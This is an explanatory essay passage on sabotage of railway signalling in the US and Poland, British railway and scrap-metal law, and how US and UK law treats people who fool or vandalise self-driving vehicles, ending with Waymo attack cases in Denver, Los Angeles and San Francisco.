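False readings can also create danger at level crossings and through automatic braking, even when the signals work as designed. A level crossing has to warn drivers shortly before a train arrives and let them cross the rest of the time, so it can't stay closed whenever something is wrong. False input can shorten the warning or remove it. Automatic braking protects a train whose driver misses a red signal, but a sudden emergency stop puts great force on the couplings of a long freight train.

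Railways can reduce these risks with a second kind of detector. British crossings also use treadles, devices beside the rail that respond to a passing wheel. Some lines replace track circuits with axle counters, which count wheels into and out of a section and aren't affected by an electrical connection between the rails. However, a railway that switches to axle counters loses some protection against broken rails, which axle counters can't detect.

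### The Washington State case

In 2020 someone began placing shunts, devices that imitate a train, on the tracks of the freight railway BNSF north of Seattle. The sworn complaint, *United States of America v. Ellen Brennan Reiche and Samantha Frances Brooks* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020), reports at least 41 occasions between 19 January and 27 November. Three days after the first, an anonymous post on an anarchist website claimed responsibility. It described the action as support for Indigenous opponents of a pipeline in British Columbia and said the aim was to disrupt BNSF's operations.

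On at least ten occasions the devices were close enough to a road to interfere with a crossing. The worst confirmed incident happened on the night of 11 October, when people placed devices at three locations. One device triggered the automatic brakes on a train that included 12 cars of hazardous material, including flammable gas. The braking force broke a coupling, and the train separated in a residential area. It did not derail, but according to the complaint, it could have.

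BNSF had put motion-sensing cameras beside the line. Late on 28 November, one of them photographed a person on the track near Bellingham and sent the picture to Tyler Nies, a deputy chief in the railway's police force. Nies asked the county sheriff to send deputies, then opened the railway's dispatch system. At about 11:41 p.m., the system briefly showed the track as occupied where the camera had photographed the trespasser.

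The first deputy to arrive saw two women, Ellen Reiche and Samantha Brooks, bending over the rails. Reiche said they were looking for her keys, although they had no torch or phone. The deputies detained both women for trespassing and found a device on the track. Reiche's bag held wire similar to the wire used in earlier incidents. According to *Bellingham, Washington, woman sentenced to prison for ‘shunt’ attack on BNSF track*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, a train with 97 tank cars of crude oil was due shortly afterwards.

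Prosecutors charged both women under 18 U.S.C. § 1992, the federal law on terrorist attacks and other violence against railways. *Pair charged with interfering with safety on railroad tracks* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020) gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The law covers impairing a railway signal system, so the charge did not require a crash or even a delayed train.

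Brooks pleaded guilty in July 2021 and received six months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release that included four months of home confinement. A jury convicted Reiche after a two-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Bellingham, Washington woman convicted of ‘shunt’ attack on BNSF Railroad* (2021). Prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison. In December 2021 the judge imposed 12 months and a day, with three years of supervised release and 100 hours of community service.

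Reiche appealed against the sentence, arguing that she had not known the act was dangerous. She told the court that she had learned about it from activist websites and believed it was an "entirely safe" form of protest. One of the web pages she submitted called it "rail sabotage" and advised readers to be careful with fingerprints and DNA.

A finding of reckless endangerment raised the starting point on the federal sentencing scale from level 9 to level 18. In *USA v. Ellen Reiche* (Justia, 2022), the Ninth Circuit appeal court upheld that finding against Reiche. The judges accepted that the public may not understand track circuits, but held that anyone would recognise the risk of suddenly stopping a freight train.

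The same court had reached a different result for an 18-year-old who aimed a laser pointer at an aircraft. It held that prosecutors had not shown he understood the danger to a pilot more than 2,000 feet away. By that reasoning, a person who makes a car brake suddenly on a fast road would find it hard to claim they didn't understand the danger. Someone who puts a small sticker on a sign could more plausibly argue that they expected nothing to happen, unless they had studied how to deceive the software.

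### Did the arrests solve the other incidents?

The complaint's count of 41 incidents ends the day before the arrests, so the device found on 28 November was at least the 42nd. The charges covered only that device, so prosecutors obtained convictions for about one incident in 42, or 2.4%. Federal convictions for laser strikes were much rarer, at about one for every 675 reports.

The two prison terms total about 18 months, or 13 days per known incident, compared with less than a day per reported laser strike. The difference is mostly because conviction was more likely in the railway cases. Even that result took the FBI's terrorism task force and the railway's police, working together, more than ten months.

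The people arrested may have been responsible for more of the campaign than they were charged with. According to the complaint, the recovered devices used the same types of wire and magnets, and some turned up repeatedly in the same places. That would fit either a small group or several groups following the same published instructions. Prosecutors did not have to establish which, because they could prove the November offence without doing so.

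It is also unclear whether the campaign ended. Lerner (2023), in *Woman who tampered with BNSF train tracks to be released next month*, could not confirm any further devices or other attacks on BNSF's tracks in 2021 or 2022. But the FBI said it does not collect figures on such incidents, and BNSF did not answer the newspaper's questions. If the devices did stop appearing, fear of prison may be the reason, but it is also possible that the convicted women were responsible for many of them or that interest in the pipeline protest faded.

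On 22 December, 24 days after the arrests, an oil train derailed near Custer, in the same county. Ten cars left the track, 29,000 gallons of crude oil spilled, and officials evacuated 120 people. A union representative told BNSF's investigators that it was sabotage "without a doubt". The federal railway regulator listed "possible vandalism" as a contributing cause, along with BNSF management's failure to tell employees about earlier vandalism. The regulator did not link the derailment to the track devices, and Lerner reports no arrests for the derailment.

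The regulator's criticism suggests that warning train crews about tampering is an inexpensive defence that works even if nobody is caught. Crews who know that somebody has been tampering with a line can inspect their train more carefully after an unexpected stop. A robotaxi company could likewise warn its remote operators, and other companies, as soon as a trick appears on one street.

### Poland's emergency-stop signal

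The Polish railways have a radio signal called radio-stop that halts every train within range. They introduced it after a freight train left Otłoczyn without permission in August 1980 and hit a passenger train, killing 67 people. Signalling staff knew the trains were heading towards each other but had no way to stop them.

The signal has to work instantly in an emergency, and it stops trains no matter who sends it. Poland's rail regulator warned in its safety report for 2018 that the signal was so simple that outsiders could easily transmit it, according to Z Biegiem Szyn's *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in a Polish railway magazine. The radio equipment is cheap and widely available. The regulator recorded hundreds of unauthorised signals every year. Thieves sent some of them to stop freight trains and steal fuel or gravel.

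| Year | Unauthorised radio-stop signals |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 541 |
| 2019 | 709 |
| 2020 | 537 |
| 2021 | 557 |
| 2022 | 482 |

Few senders faced any consequences. Poland's accident investigation commission, which keeps its own count, recorded 706 uses of the signal in 2021, including legitimate ones by railway staff. Nobody could identify the sender in 460 of them, or 65%. In 2018, the state audit office had criticised the infrastructure company, PKP PLK, for doing little more than recording cases and opening inquiries, and had judged the railway guards' efforts to find offenders ineffective.

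The audit office also found that radio-stop had prevented 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017. PKP PLK recorded 1,873 unauthorised signals in the same period, or about 32 for every accident prevented. That ratio can still be acceptable if a false alarm delays trains by only a few minutes. Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn* reports that when somebody stopped five trains on the line between Warsaw and Białystok in 2023, the trains were moving again within minutes. Making trains ignore unverified signals would prevent most of the needless stops, but people could die if the verification system rejected a genuine warning.

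The problem drew international attention on 25 August 2023, when somebody repeatedly sent the signal near Szczecin, in the north-west. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports delays to more than 20 services. The Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin also played over the railway's radios. PKP PLK said passengers had not been in danger.

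Two days later police arrested a 29-year-old police officer and a 24-year-old acquaintance in Białystok, on the other side of the country. A court ordered both men held for three months, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) reports that police seized radio equipment from their homes.

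The disruption continued after the arrests. The following Tuesday, unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. The two men were already in custody, so other people must have sent the signals. News coverage may have encouraged imitators by making the trick known.

One Polish security official had no doubt that the incidents were part of a Russian strategy. But Stanisław Żaryn, the deputy coordinator of the special services, told reporters in comments quoted by Z Biegiem Szyn that Russia had an interest in destabilising Poland, but that officials had no information showing that the incidents resulted directly from Russian action. The anthem proves little, since anyone can play a recording. According to the regulator's figures, hundreds of false signals a year were normal long before 2023.

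The Białystok case did reach trial. Ground News' *The Trial over Illegal Train Stops Has Concluded*, a short summary of a Polish newspaper report, describes two defendants, one a police officer, who were awaiting a verdict and faced prison terms of three and a half years and one and a half years.

A later case shows how much effort it can take to find one person. From March 2024, somebody repeatedly stopped trains on bridges in Wrocław. Police and the internal security agency (ABW) caught a 57-year-old man in the act on 3 April 2025, according to ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* (2025). The operation took several months and involved military counterintelligence, the cybercrime police, the railway guards and the telecommunications regulator.

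ABW, the internal security agency, said the man had created a risk of a large-scale disaster, while PKP PLK had described the Szczecin incidents as a threat only to the timetable. Both can be partly right. Signals protect a stopped train from the one behind it, but sudden braking can injure passengers or damage freight, and repeated stops give staff more chances to make a mistake.

Poland was already replacing its old railway radios with a digital system that checks who is calling, and in 2023 it planned to finish by 2025. But the old emergency signal could still stop trains in Wrocław in April 2025. A railway can't easily switch off such a signal while some trains still depend on it, so the weakness remains until the replacement is nearly complete.

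### The American end-of-train radio

American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last car reports the brake pressure to the locomotive by radio, and the driver can use the same link to apply the brakes from the rear of the train. The messages include a code that detects accidental errors, but nothing that proves who sent them. An outsider could therefore stop the train by imitating the locomotive's messages.

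The security researcher Neil Smith reported the problem to the US government in 2012. Another researcher, Eric Reuter, found it independently and presented it at a hacking conference in 2018. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, did not publish a formal advisory until July 2025. At that point the rail industry planned to begin installing a more secure replacement in 2026, 14 years after Smith's report.

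CISA said that an attacker would need to be near the railway and have specialist knowledge and equipment, and it knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. This may help explain why the industry did not hurry to fix it. The industry also had tens of thousands of devices to replace, and the equipment has to remain compatible across the network because locomotives and cars move between companies. The lack of known attacks is reassuring, but it depended partly on nobody making the attack easier to copy. The interference in Poland suggests how common such attacks can become once the equipment is cheap and the method well known.

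Long delays like this make deterrence more important, because for years it may be the only protection against someone who has learned the trick. They also weaken the case for relying on deterrence indefinitely, since more people are likely to learn the trick over time.

### Britain's railway offences

Parliament made railway interference a serious crime in 1861, and the main offences still apply in England and Wales. Under the Offences against the Person Act, anyone who puts an object on the track or tampers with a signal, intending to endanger passengers, can receive life imprisonment. The Malicious Damage Act of the same year sets the same maximum for doing these things with intent to obstruct or damage a train.

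Both Acts also contain lesser offences for people without such an intention. Endangering passengers or obstructing a train through an unlawful act or wilful neglect carries up to two years in prison. Ordinary trespass on the railway carries only a fine of up to £1,000.

The Acts' wording is still relevant to self-driving cars. It covers people who show a false signal or hide a real one, which are the two basic ways of deceiving a car's sign reader. Obstructing a train is also an offence whether or not anyone is misled. Britain's 2018 laser law, by contrast, may not protect a vehicle without a driver.

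As with lasers, a maximum sentence that stays the same can't explain why offending rises or falls. The range of railway offences is more useful. Prosecutors can charge a teenager with trespass for walking along the track, charge someone with obstruction for leaving a shopping trolley on it, and reserve the most serious charge for a person who wanted a derailment. A law against tampering with cars would need a similar range, since its offenders would vary just as widely.

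### Cable theft and the scrap-metal rules

Thieves who steal copper from signalling and power cables cause some of the same disruption, though they have no interest in trains. When somebody cuts a signalling cable, signals turn red as a fail-safe and stay red until engineers repair the cable. Cable theft was a major source of delay on British railways around 2011, when copper was close to a record price.

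The government's main response was to make stolen metal harder to sell. In January 2012 police in north-east England began Operation Tornado, a scheme that later spread to other areas, in which scrap dealers agreed to ask cash sellers for identification. A ban on paying cash for scrap took effect in England and Wales in December 2012, and the Scrap Metal Dealers Act 2013 required dealers to hold a council licence and verify every seller's name and address. In Clarke's terms, the rules increased the risk of selling stolen cable and made the reward harder to collect.

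Metal theft fell sharply, but the price of metal also fell. Copper cost about $10,000 a tonne in early 2011 and was more than a quarter cheaper by the end of 2013. Theft would probably have declined somewhat even without new rules, because stolen cable was worth less.

A Home Office evaluation published in 2015 allowed for metal prices and the general fall in theft, and still found a substantial reduction in metal theft associated with the measures. That is better evidence than a comparison of years, but it supports the measures as a package rather than the 2013 Act alone, because the police operation and the cash ban came before the Act and the government also funded extra enforcement.

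The rules on scrap dealers had an advantage over guarding the cables, because Britain has thousands of miles of railway and far fewer dealers. The same checks also made it harder to sell lead stolen from a church roof, so thieves had less scope to switch to other targets.

Similar checks could help if people started stealing sensors or batteries from delivery robots to sell. They wouldn't stop people from using stickers, cones or signs to give a robot false instructions, because that doesn't require a buyer. The women in Washington State, for example, were trying to stop an oil train, not make money.

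### Which advantages would a robotaxi have?

Tampering is easier to police on a railway because the track is private. Few innocent people pass a camera beside a remote line at midnight, and the deputies near Bellingham could detain the women for trespassing before finding the device. Anyone may stand beside a stop sign, however, so police would need some other reason to stop a person there, and a camera at a city junction would photograph thousands of people a day.

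The Bellingham arrests also depended on close cooperation between the railway and the authorities. Nies could combine a photograph with a live reading from the track, and already knew about the earlier incidents. On a city street, the robotaxi company has the vehicle's data, the road authority owns the sign, and the local police may never have heard of this kind of tampering. Unless they share reports, none of them is likely to notice that several minor faults form a pattern.

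Fail-safe stopping is harder to transfer from railways to road vehicles. When a train stops, the signals behind it hold other trains back. Self-driving vehicles have a safe fallback too, but nothing automatically stops the traffic behind a robotaxi that halts in a fast lane, and a stationary car can block an ambulance. Stopping is safe for a train in nearly every case, but a car has to judge where and how to stop, using some of the sensors whose readings are in doubt.

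Robotaxis have some advantages over railways. They carry their own cameras, while BNSF had to guess where to put cameras along the line. Their makers can also update a whole fleet's software without waiting for other companies to replace compatible radios, so a delay of 13 years is hard to excuse when software alone can fix the problem. A flaw that needs new sensors or brakes could take much longer to fix, and in the meantime the company might have to keep its cars away from the places where the trick is most dangerous.

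## Is it a crime to fool a self-driving vehicle?

Fooling a self-driving vehicle is usually a crime, though rarely because of the deception itself. Someone who puts a misleading sticker on a stop sign may break a law against marking signs, damaging property or endangering road users, and most of those laws apply even if no machine ever detects the sticker. Anti-hacking law fits such cases badly because legislators wrote it to deal with people who break into computers.

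### Does a misleading sign hack the car?

The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues asked whether the Act covers someone who deceives a machine without breaking into it. Three of them had worked on the 2017 sticker experiments.

The Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. It is also an offence to transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Courts interpret "computer" so broadly that a robotaxi would almost certainly qualify. But someone who puts up a misleading sign doesn't access the car's computer, because the car's camera records the sign along with everything else in the street. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on the second offence and argue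 that the sign transmitted information to the car.

Earlier cases give some support to both sides. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court treated a radio signal that jammed a police and emergency dispatch system as a transmission. Another court held that swarms of phone calls and emails caused damage because they made a company's systems harder to use. A sign that stops a robotaxi could cause damage in the same way. In *United States v. Kane*, however, a gambler found that a poker machine registered a win when he pressed its buttons in a certain order. The court declined to apply the Act because he had not bypassed any security measure. Someone who shows a car a false sign is likewise using an input that its designers left open to everybody.

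Aiming a laser at a lidar sensor is closer to jamming a radio, because the attacker sends a signal to the machine. Calo and colleagues think it is a stretch to describe a small change to the visible world that way.

They apply the Act to five invented cases:

- A violent man buys a local television advertisement containing a hidden sound, which makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location.
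- The founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and collides with another vehicle, injuring someone.
- A shoplifter wears make-up that leads a shop's facial-recognition software to mistake her for someone else.
- Teenagers send a lender thousands of pictures of skateboarders labelled as cautious people. Its software learns the lesson, and one of the teenagers gets a loan and defaults.
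- An employee who is allowed to use a medical model questions it in a way that reveals the patient data used to train it.

Calo and colleagues conclude that the law is unclear in all five cases, and that the founder is especially hard to distinguish from the shoplifter. Both change what a camera records so that software will misread it. Physical injury can't be the dividing line, because a deceived car often hurts nobody, and the Act requires no harm when the computer belongs to the government and serves a security purpose. If a court convicted the founder of hacking, a later court might have to convict a traveller who wore make-up to avoid recognition by airport security cameras. The Act also punishes attempts, so Calo and colleagues ask whether someone who defaces a stop sign is attempting to attack every car that passes, even those with a human driver.

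Ordinary law already distinguishes between the two cases, because the founder had no right to alter a stop sign, while anyone may put make-up on their own face. Laws about road signs would cover the founder and theft law would cover the shoplifter, without making it a crime to avoid a camera. This is a good reason to reserve anti-hacking law for people who break into computer systems.

A broad interpretation of the Act could also discourage useful research, because the Act has no exception for it. Wang and colleagues had to show altered signs to four cars on the market to find out how they responded. A company that wanted to avoid embarrassment might threaten to sue over such a test. Calo and colleagues recommended an exemption for research into how well AI systems resist attack, and clearer limits on what prosecutors can charge.

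### Later American decisions

The Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a number plate in exchange for money. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and held that he had not exceeded his authorised access because that part of the database was open to him, whatever his reason for using it.

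In 2022 a federal appeal court used the same comparison in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. It found that a company copying data from public web pages was probably not accessing them without authorisation, because such pages have no gate. A camera recording a public street has no gate either, so the access offence now seems even less likely to cover a misleading sign.

Neither case decided whether a sign can transmit damaging information. *Van Buren* helps a defendant somewhat, because the majority said the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files, and a car that misreads a sign may be working exactly as programmed.

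In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a later administration could withdraw that policy, and it doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

### What British law already covered

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend changes to the law, concluded in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) that most conceivable interference was already criminal. It is an offence to obstruct the highway, damage a vehicle or hack into its software. Drivers who cut in front of a self-driving car to make it brake can also be guilty of inconsiderate driving.

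In England and Wales, the most important offence for altered signs is in section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which carries up to seven years in prison. It applies to anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, puts something on or over a road, or interferes with a vehicle or traffic equipment, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the defendant wanted a crash.

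The Law Commissions thought section 22A could cover defaced signs and white lines, blocked sensors, and lasers aimed at lidar. Its coverage of lasers matters because the Commissions interpreted Britain's 2018 laser law as not protecting a vehicle with nobody in control.

The reasonable person in this test knows whatever the defendant knew. Most people would see little danger in a few stickers on a stop sign they could still read, but the danger would be obvious to an engineer who had tested the adversarial pattern on a car. It would therefore be easier to convict the engineer than a teenager who copied the design without understanding it. But if the teenager found the design on a page that explained what it did, that knowledge would count against him too.

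Scotland relies instead on a common-law offence, culpable and reckless conduct. It covers people who put the public at risk in the face of an obvious danger or with utter disregard for the consequences. In one case, a court convicted a farmer who set fire to a field for a legitimate purpose and did nothing when smoke drifted across a road. A vehicle stopped in the smoke and another ran into it, injuring the people inside. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against someone whose false sign made a robotaxi stop suddenly in traffic.

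### The gaps

The most obvious uncertainty was whether the law covered tampering with sensors. Section 25 of the same Act makes it an offence to get on to a motor vehicle on a road or in a council car park, or to tamper with its brake "or other part of its mechanism". The Law Commissions considered this offence useful for interference that was neither obviously dangerous nor lasting enough to count as criminal damage. But a camera might not be part of a car's "mechanism". One respondent to their consultation pointed out that the word normally refers to moving parts, so it might exclude solid-state electronics. Scotland's senior judges warned that a court might read the phrase as covering only parts similar to brakes.

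The law on taking vehicles had a different problem. In England and Wales, theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently, so a separate offence covers joyriders. That offence applies only to vehicles built to carry people and controlled by someone on board. The Law Commissions imagined a group of people picking up a self-driving pizza-delivery vehicle and leaving it on top of a bus shelter. This did not appear to be a crime in England, but it probably would be in Scotland, where theft also covers taking something temporarily for a "nefarious purpose".

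They also wanted a clearer offence for interference that kills. In *R v Meeking* (2012), a court convicted a woman of manslaughter because her breach of section 22A had caused a death. Legal scholars criticised the decision because section 22A requires only negligence about the danger, which they considered too weak a basis for this type of manslaughter. Prosecutors could instead try to prove gross negligence manslaughter, but its limits are uncertain.

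### The consultation

The Law Commissions asked for views on these points in November 2018 and received 178 responses. The table shows the answers they reported in *Automated Vehicles* (2019).

| Question | Answered | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are any new offences needed? | 85 | 53 | 13 | 19 |
| Should the tampering offence mention sensors? | 107 | 70 | 18 | 19 |
| Should the joyriding offence cover vehicles without seats? | 85 | 74 | 3 | 8 |
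| Should section 22A extend to Scotland? | 82 | 62 | 1 | 19 |
| Should there be a new offence for interference that causes death or serious injury? | 87 | 62 | 10 | 15 |

Only 17% of the responses came from individuals, and most of the rest came from companies, lawyers and other organisations with an interest in the subject, so these figures don't measure public opinion. More than half of respondents skipped the question about new offences, and the 53 who wanted them were 30% of all respondents.

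Supporters mainly argued that new offences would deter people and make the law clearer. Scotland's senior judges said that citizens should know what is criminal, and that relying on laws written for human drivers could lead to long arguments in court. The developer FiveAI wanted it to be an offence to "bully" or "game" a self-driving vehicle, but it also thought the publicity from naming such acts in a new law could give people ideas.

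Opponents of a new law thought the existing law was enough. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, complained that there were already too many laws, and the Metropolitan Police thought a new one would needlessly duplicate them. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans worried that a law against making self-driving cars stop could in effect ban pedestrians from crossing the road wherever they like.

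Other people raised cases where the same physical act would be innocent. A group representing transport professionals pointed out that people sometimes move roadworks signs that are blocking a pavement or cycle path. One individual feared that badly worded offences could catch independent mechanics, or researchers who interfere with vehicles to find security flaws. The Crown Prosecution Service wanted to go much further than most, and make it an offence even for owners to change a self-driving vehicle's settings in a way the manufacturer didn't permit.

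The weakest argument for a new offence was that it would deter people. It can correct a mistaken belief that an act is legal, but it doesn't make a person who alters a sign easier to find, as the American laser law showed.

The Law Commissions decided that the law was mostly "good enough for now". They warned that legislating before anyone had experience of specific problems could make the law less clear.

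In a later consultation, 86% of respondents saw merit in extending the tampering offence to the infrastructure that self-driving vehicles rely on, but the Law Commissions rejected the idea because almost all such interference was already an offence. The exceptions, such as splashing mud on a road sign, would be too minor to count as criminal damage and not dangerous enough for section 22A, and the Commissions did not think these acts should be crimes. They also dropped the plan to extend section 22A to Scotland after the Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, changed its mind and argued that the existing Scottish offence was flexible enough.

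### What Parliament enacted

Parliament acted on most of the recommendations through the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, but only one of the Act's changes to the interference offences was in force when the official text was last updated in June 2026.

Section 55 widened the tampering offence throughout Great Britain from 1 January 2026. A vehicle's mechanism now includes any equipment designed to allow, or help, something other than a person inside to control its movement. It also includes the software and other electronic information stored in that equipment. The section does not name sensors, but a robotaxi's cameras and lidar clearly help to control its movement, so someone who paints over a lens can no longer argue that the lens isn't part of the mechanism.

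The new wording is narrower than the Law Commissions' recommendation, which covered anything that is physically part of the vehicle. A door handle, for example, is part of a robotaxi but doesn't help to control its movement. Tampering under section 25 carries a maximum fine of £1,000 and no prison sentence, so a prosecutor who wanted a serious punishment would need to prove danger or damage.

Section 54 deals with deaths and serious injuries, but it was not yet in force. It would create an offence in England and Wales with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors would have to prove that:

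- the person broke section 22A;
- this caused an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction; and
- the infraction killed or seriously injured someone else.

The requirement for a traffic infraction, which was not in the Law Commissions' recommendation, could matter a great deal. If a sticker hides a stop sign and the car drives into a junction without stopping, the infraction is fairly clear. But if a false stop sign makes the car brake and a motorcyclist hits it from behind, the car may have broken no traffic rule. The attacker could then be charged only with the ordinary section 22A offence or manslaughter.

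The offence also covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and the authorisation scheme was not in force in June 2026 either. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* reports that a separate permit system for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. Companies might therefore carry passengers before section 54 applies. If interference caused a death before then, prosecutors would have to rely on the older offences.

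The change to the joyriding offence had not taken effect either. The Law Commissions wanted the offence to cover every motor vehicle, but Parliament extended it only to authorised ones. A small delivery robot that never needs authorisation as a road vehicle could therefore remain outside the offence, so the people who put one on a bus shelter might still not be guilty of taking it.

### A sticker that damages nothing

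Suppose somebody puts a sticker with a printed pattern on a stop sign at night. Human drivers can still read the sign, but one robotaxi fails to recognise it and drives through an empty junction. Nobody is hurt, and a road crew peels the sticker off in the morning without leaving a mark.

| Place | Law | Is the sticker an offence? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Doubtful |
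| California | Rule against attaching material to traffic signs | Yes |
| England and Wales | Section 22A: causing danger to road users | Yes, if the person knew what the pattern could do |
| England and Wales | Criminal damage | Probably not |
| England and Wales | Section 25: tampering with a vehicle | Probably not |
| England and Wales | Highways Act 1980: unauthorised marks | Probably |
| Scotland | Roads (Scotland) Act 1984: fixing something to a traffic sign | Yes |

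A state doesn't need a special law about automated vehicles to prosecute someone for putting a sticker on a traffic sign to fool one. California's vehicle code bans people from attaching any material to an official traffic sign without authority, whether or not it damages the sign, misleads anyone or was meant as a joke. Arizona, where robotaxis also operate, prohibits altering or defacing a sign, or attempting to.

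The federal case would be harder, even if a court accepted that a sign can transmit information. Calo and colleagues explain that unless the government uses the computer for purposes such as national security, prosecutors must show at least $5,000 of damage or another serious consequence, such as an injury or a threat to public safety. Harm to ten or more computers within a year also qualifies under the Act. One sticker at a busy junction could affect ten robotaxis in a morning if the whole fleet shared the flaw.

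In England and Wales, whether the sticker counts as criminal damage depends on how easily it comes off. Courts have decided that water-soluble paint on a pavement was damage, but that spit on a raincoat was not, because somebody could simply wipe it away. Prosecutors in Denver raised a similar doubt about the eggs.

The tampering offence probably doesn't apply because the person never touched the car. Section 55 does leave room for an ingenious argument that showing a car a false sign is tampering. Most of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested stored signs in memory, so a false sign could change the electronic information that now counts as part of the mechanism. But the courts say that tampering means "something more than mere touching", so they might be reluctant to apply the offence to someone who didn't touch the car at all.

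Britain's anti-hacking law may go further than the American one. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not require access to a computer. It covers any unauthorised "act in relation to a computer" that is intended to impair the computer's operation. Putting up a sign designed to make a car's software fail could arguably meet that definition. So could wearing make-up designed to defeat a facial-recognition camera, which would again raise the problem Calo and colleagues identified.

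The Highways Act fits better. It prohibits fixing a picture, sign or other mark to a structure in the highway without permission or a reasonable excuse, with a maximum fine of £2,500. Scotland has a similar offence that specifically mentions traffic signs. The sticker would therefore probably be illegal under both laws, even though the Law Commissions accepted that a splash of mud would go unpunished.

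Australia plans to include offences of third-party interference in its national reforms for automated vehicles. If the final wording requires proof of danger or of an effect on a vehicle's driving, prosecutors will face the same difficulty as under section 22A. They would need evidence of what the sticker's pattern could do, and perhaps the car's records. Under a ban on marking signs, they would only need to prove that the accused put the sticker on the sign.

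These simple laws stop working when the person doesn't touch an existing sign. A resident could put a realistic stop sign in a front garden, or a poster in a window with text meant to instruct a delivery robot. California's vehicle code still covers this, because it also prohibits displaying imitation traffic signs, or signs that attempt to direct traffic, in view of a highway. It is less clear whether section 22A applies. The garden is not on or over the road, and the fake sign is not traffic equipment, so prosecutors would have to argue that the resident had interfered with passing vehicles. Lawmakers who wanted to close this gap would need to consider intention, since one respondent to the Law Commissions pointed out that even a new shopfront could confuse a self-driving car.

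## Are people who attack robotaxis and delivery robots caught?

Police have caught some of the people who attack robotaxis, but video from the cars' cameras is not always enough. A Waymo records its surroundings as it drives, so anyone who damages one in the street will probably appear on video. But as happened in Denver, police may be unable to identify the person from the video, and prosecutors may doubt that the act was a crime even when police have a name.

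### The Denver egg attacks

Waymo began a limited service in Denver in September 2026, covering about 60 square miles. According to the news report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), the man suspected of the 30 or more egg attacks there would stop in front of a Waymo and surround it with orange cones so that it couldn't leave. He would then throw eggs, sometimes from inside his own car, and drive away. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the cones work because Waymo's software treats them as marking places the car must not enter.

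Police have photographs and video of a man with a beard and a brown ponytail. They also traced his silver Toyota Corolla to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, but in late November they still had not identified him. The leasing company presumably knows who had the car on each date, so police may be able to get his name if they have legal grounds to demand it. Waymo had also given police little information, since its investigator had reported only seven of the 30 attacks.

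Tangermann suggests that the man may resent driverless taxis because Lyft competes with Waymo. Nobody has shown that he drives for Lyft, so the car's registration is weak evidence of that motive.

Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney, said, "Because there was no damage, we don’t believe that a crime was committed." This explains the decision about the eggs, but not about the cones or the Corolla parked in the Waymo's way, because obstruction can be an offence even when it causes no damage.

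Waymo counts the lost service and the cleaning as damage, but accounts differ on what its $2,000 cleaning figure covers. Tangermann gives it as the rough total for the incidents, while Stumpf writes that cleaning cost up to that amount. The average cleaning cost per attack would be about $67 if the figure covers all 30 attacks, or about $286 if it covers only the seven that Waymo reported. Lost fares would add to that, but the sums are still small enough that prosecutors have little incentive to test whether a court would accept a cleaning bill as damage.

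Jablow also said that the district attorney's office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to stop the man. Waymo said it would support officers who decided to take action. Nobody had filed charges when Stumpf wrote on 3 December. Meanwhile, people in Denver have learned from news coverage that egging a robotaxi might not be a crime.

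### Cases that led to arrests or lawsuits

Police can catch attackers more easily when somebody calls during the attack. In July 2026 a caller told Los Angeles police that a man was on top of a car in East Hollywood, damaging its windscreen. Officers came and arrested him on suspicion of vandalism, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). A bystander had filmed him pulling devices off the driverless car's roof.

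People who attack repeatedly also give police more chances to catch them. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with attacking Waymos four times in less than six weeks. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office alleges that he damaged two of the cars within half an hour (*Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). In the last attack, he allegedly caved in the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside.

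Prosecutors also alleged that he was on release in other felony cases at the time, including one involving damage to a Waymo. If that is true, a previous arrest had not deterred him. Prosecutors asked the court to keep him in custody until trial, which would protect the cars whether or not he feared punishment.

Crowds are harder to deal with. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, people broke the windows of an empty Waymo and set off fireworks inside it (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*). The fire destroyed the car. Police identified a 14-year-old boy as a suspect and searched his home on 27 March, 46 days later. Prosecutors filed charges, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024).

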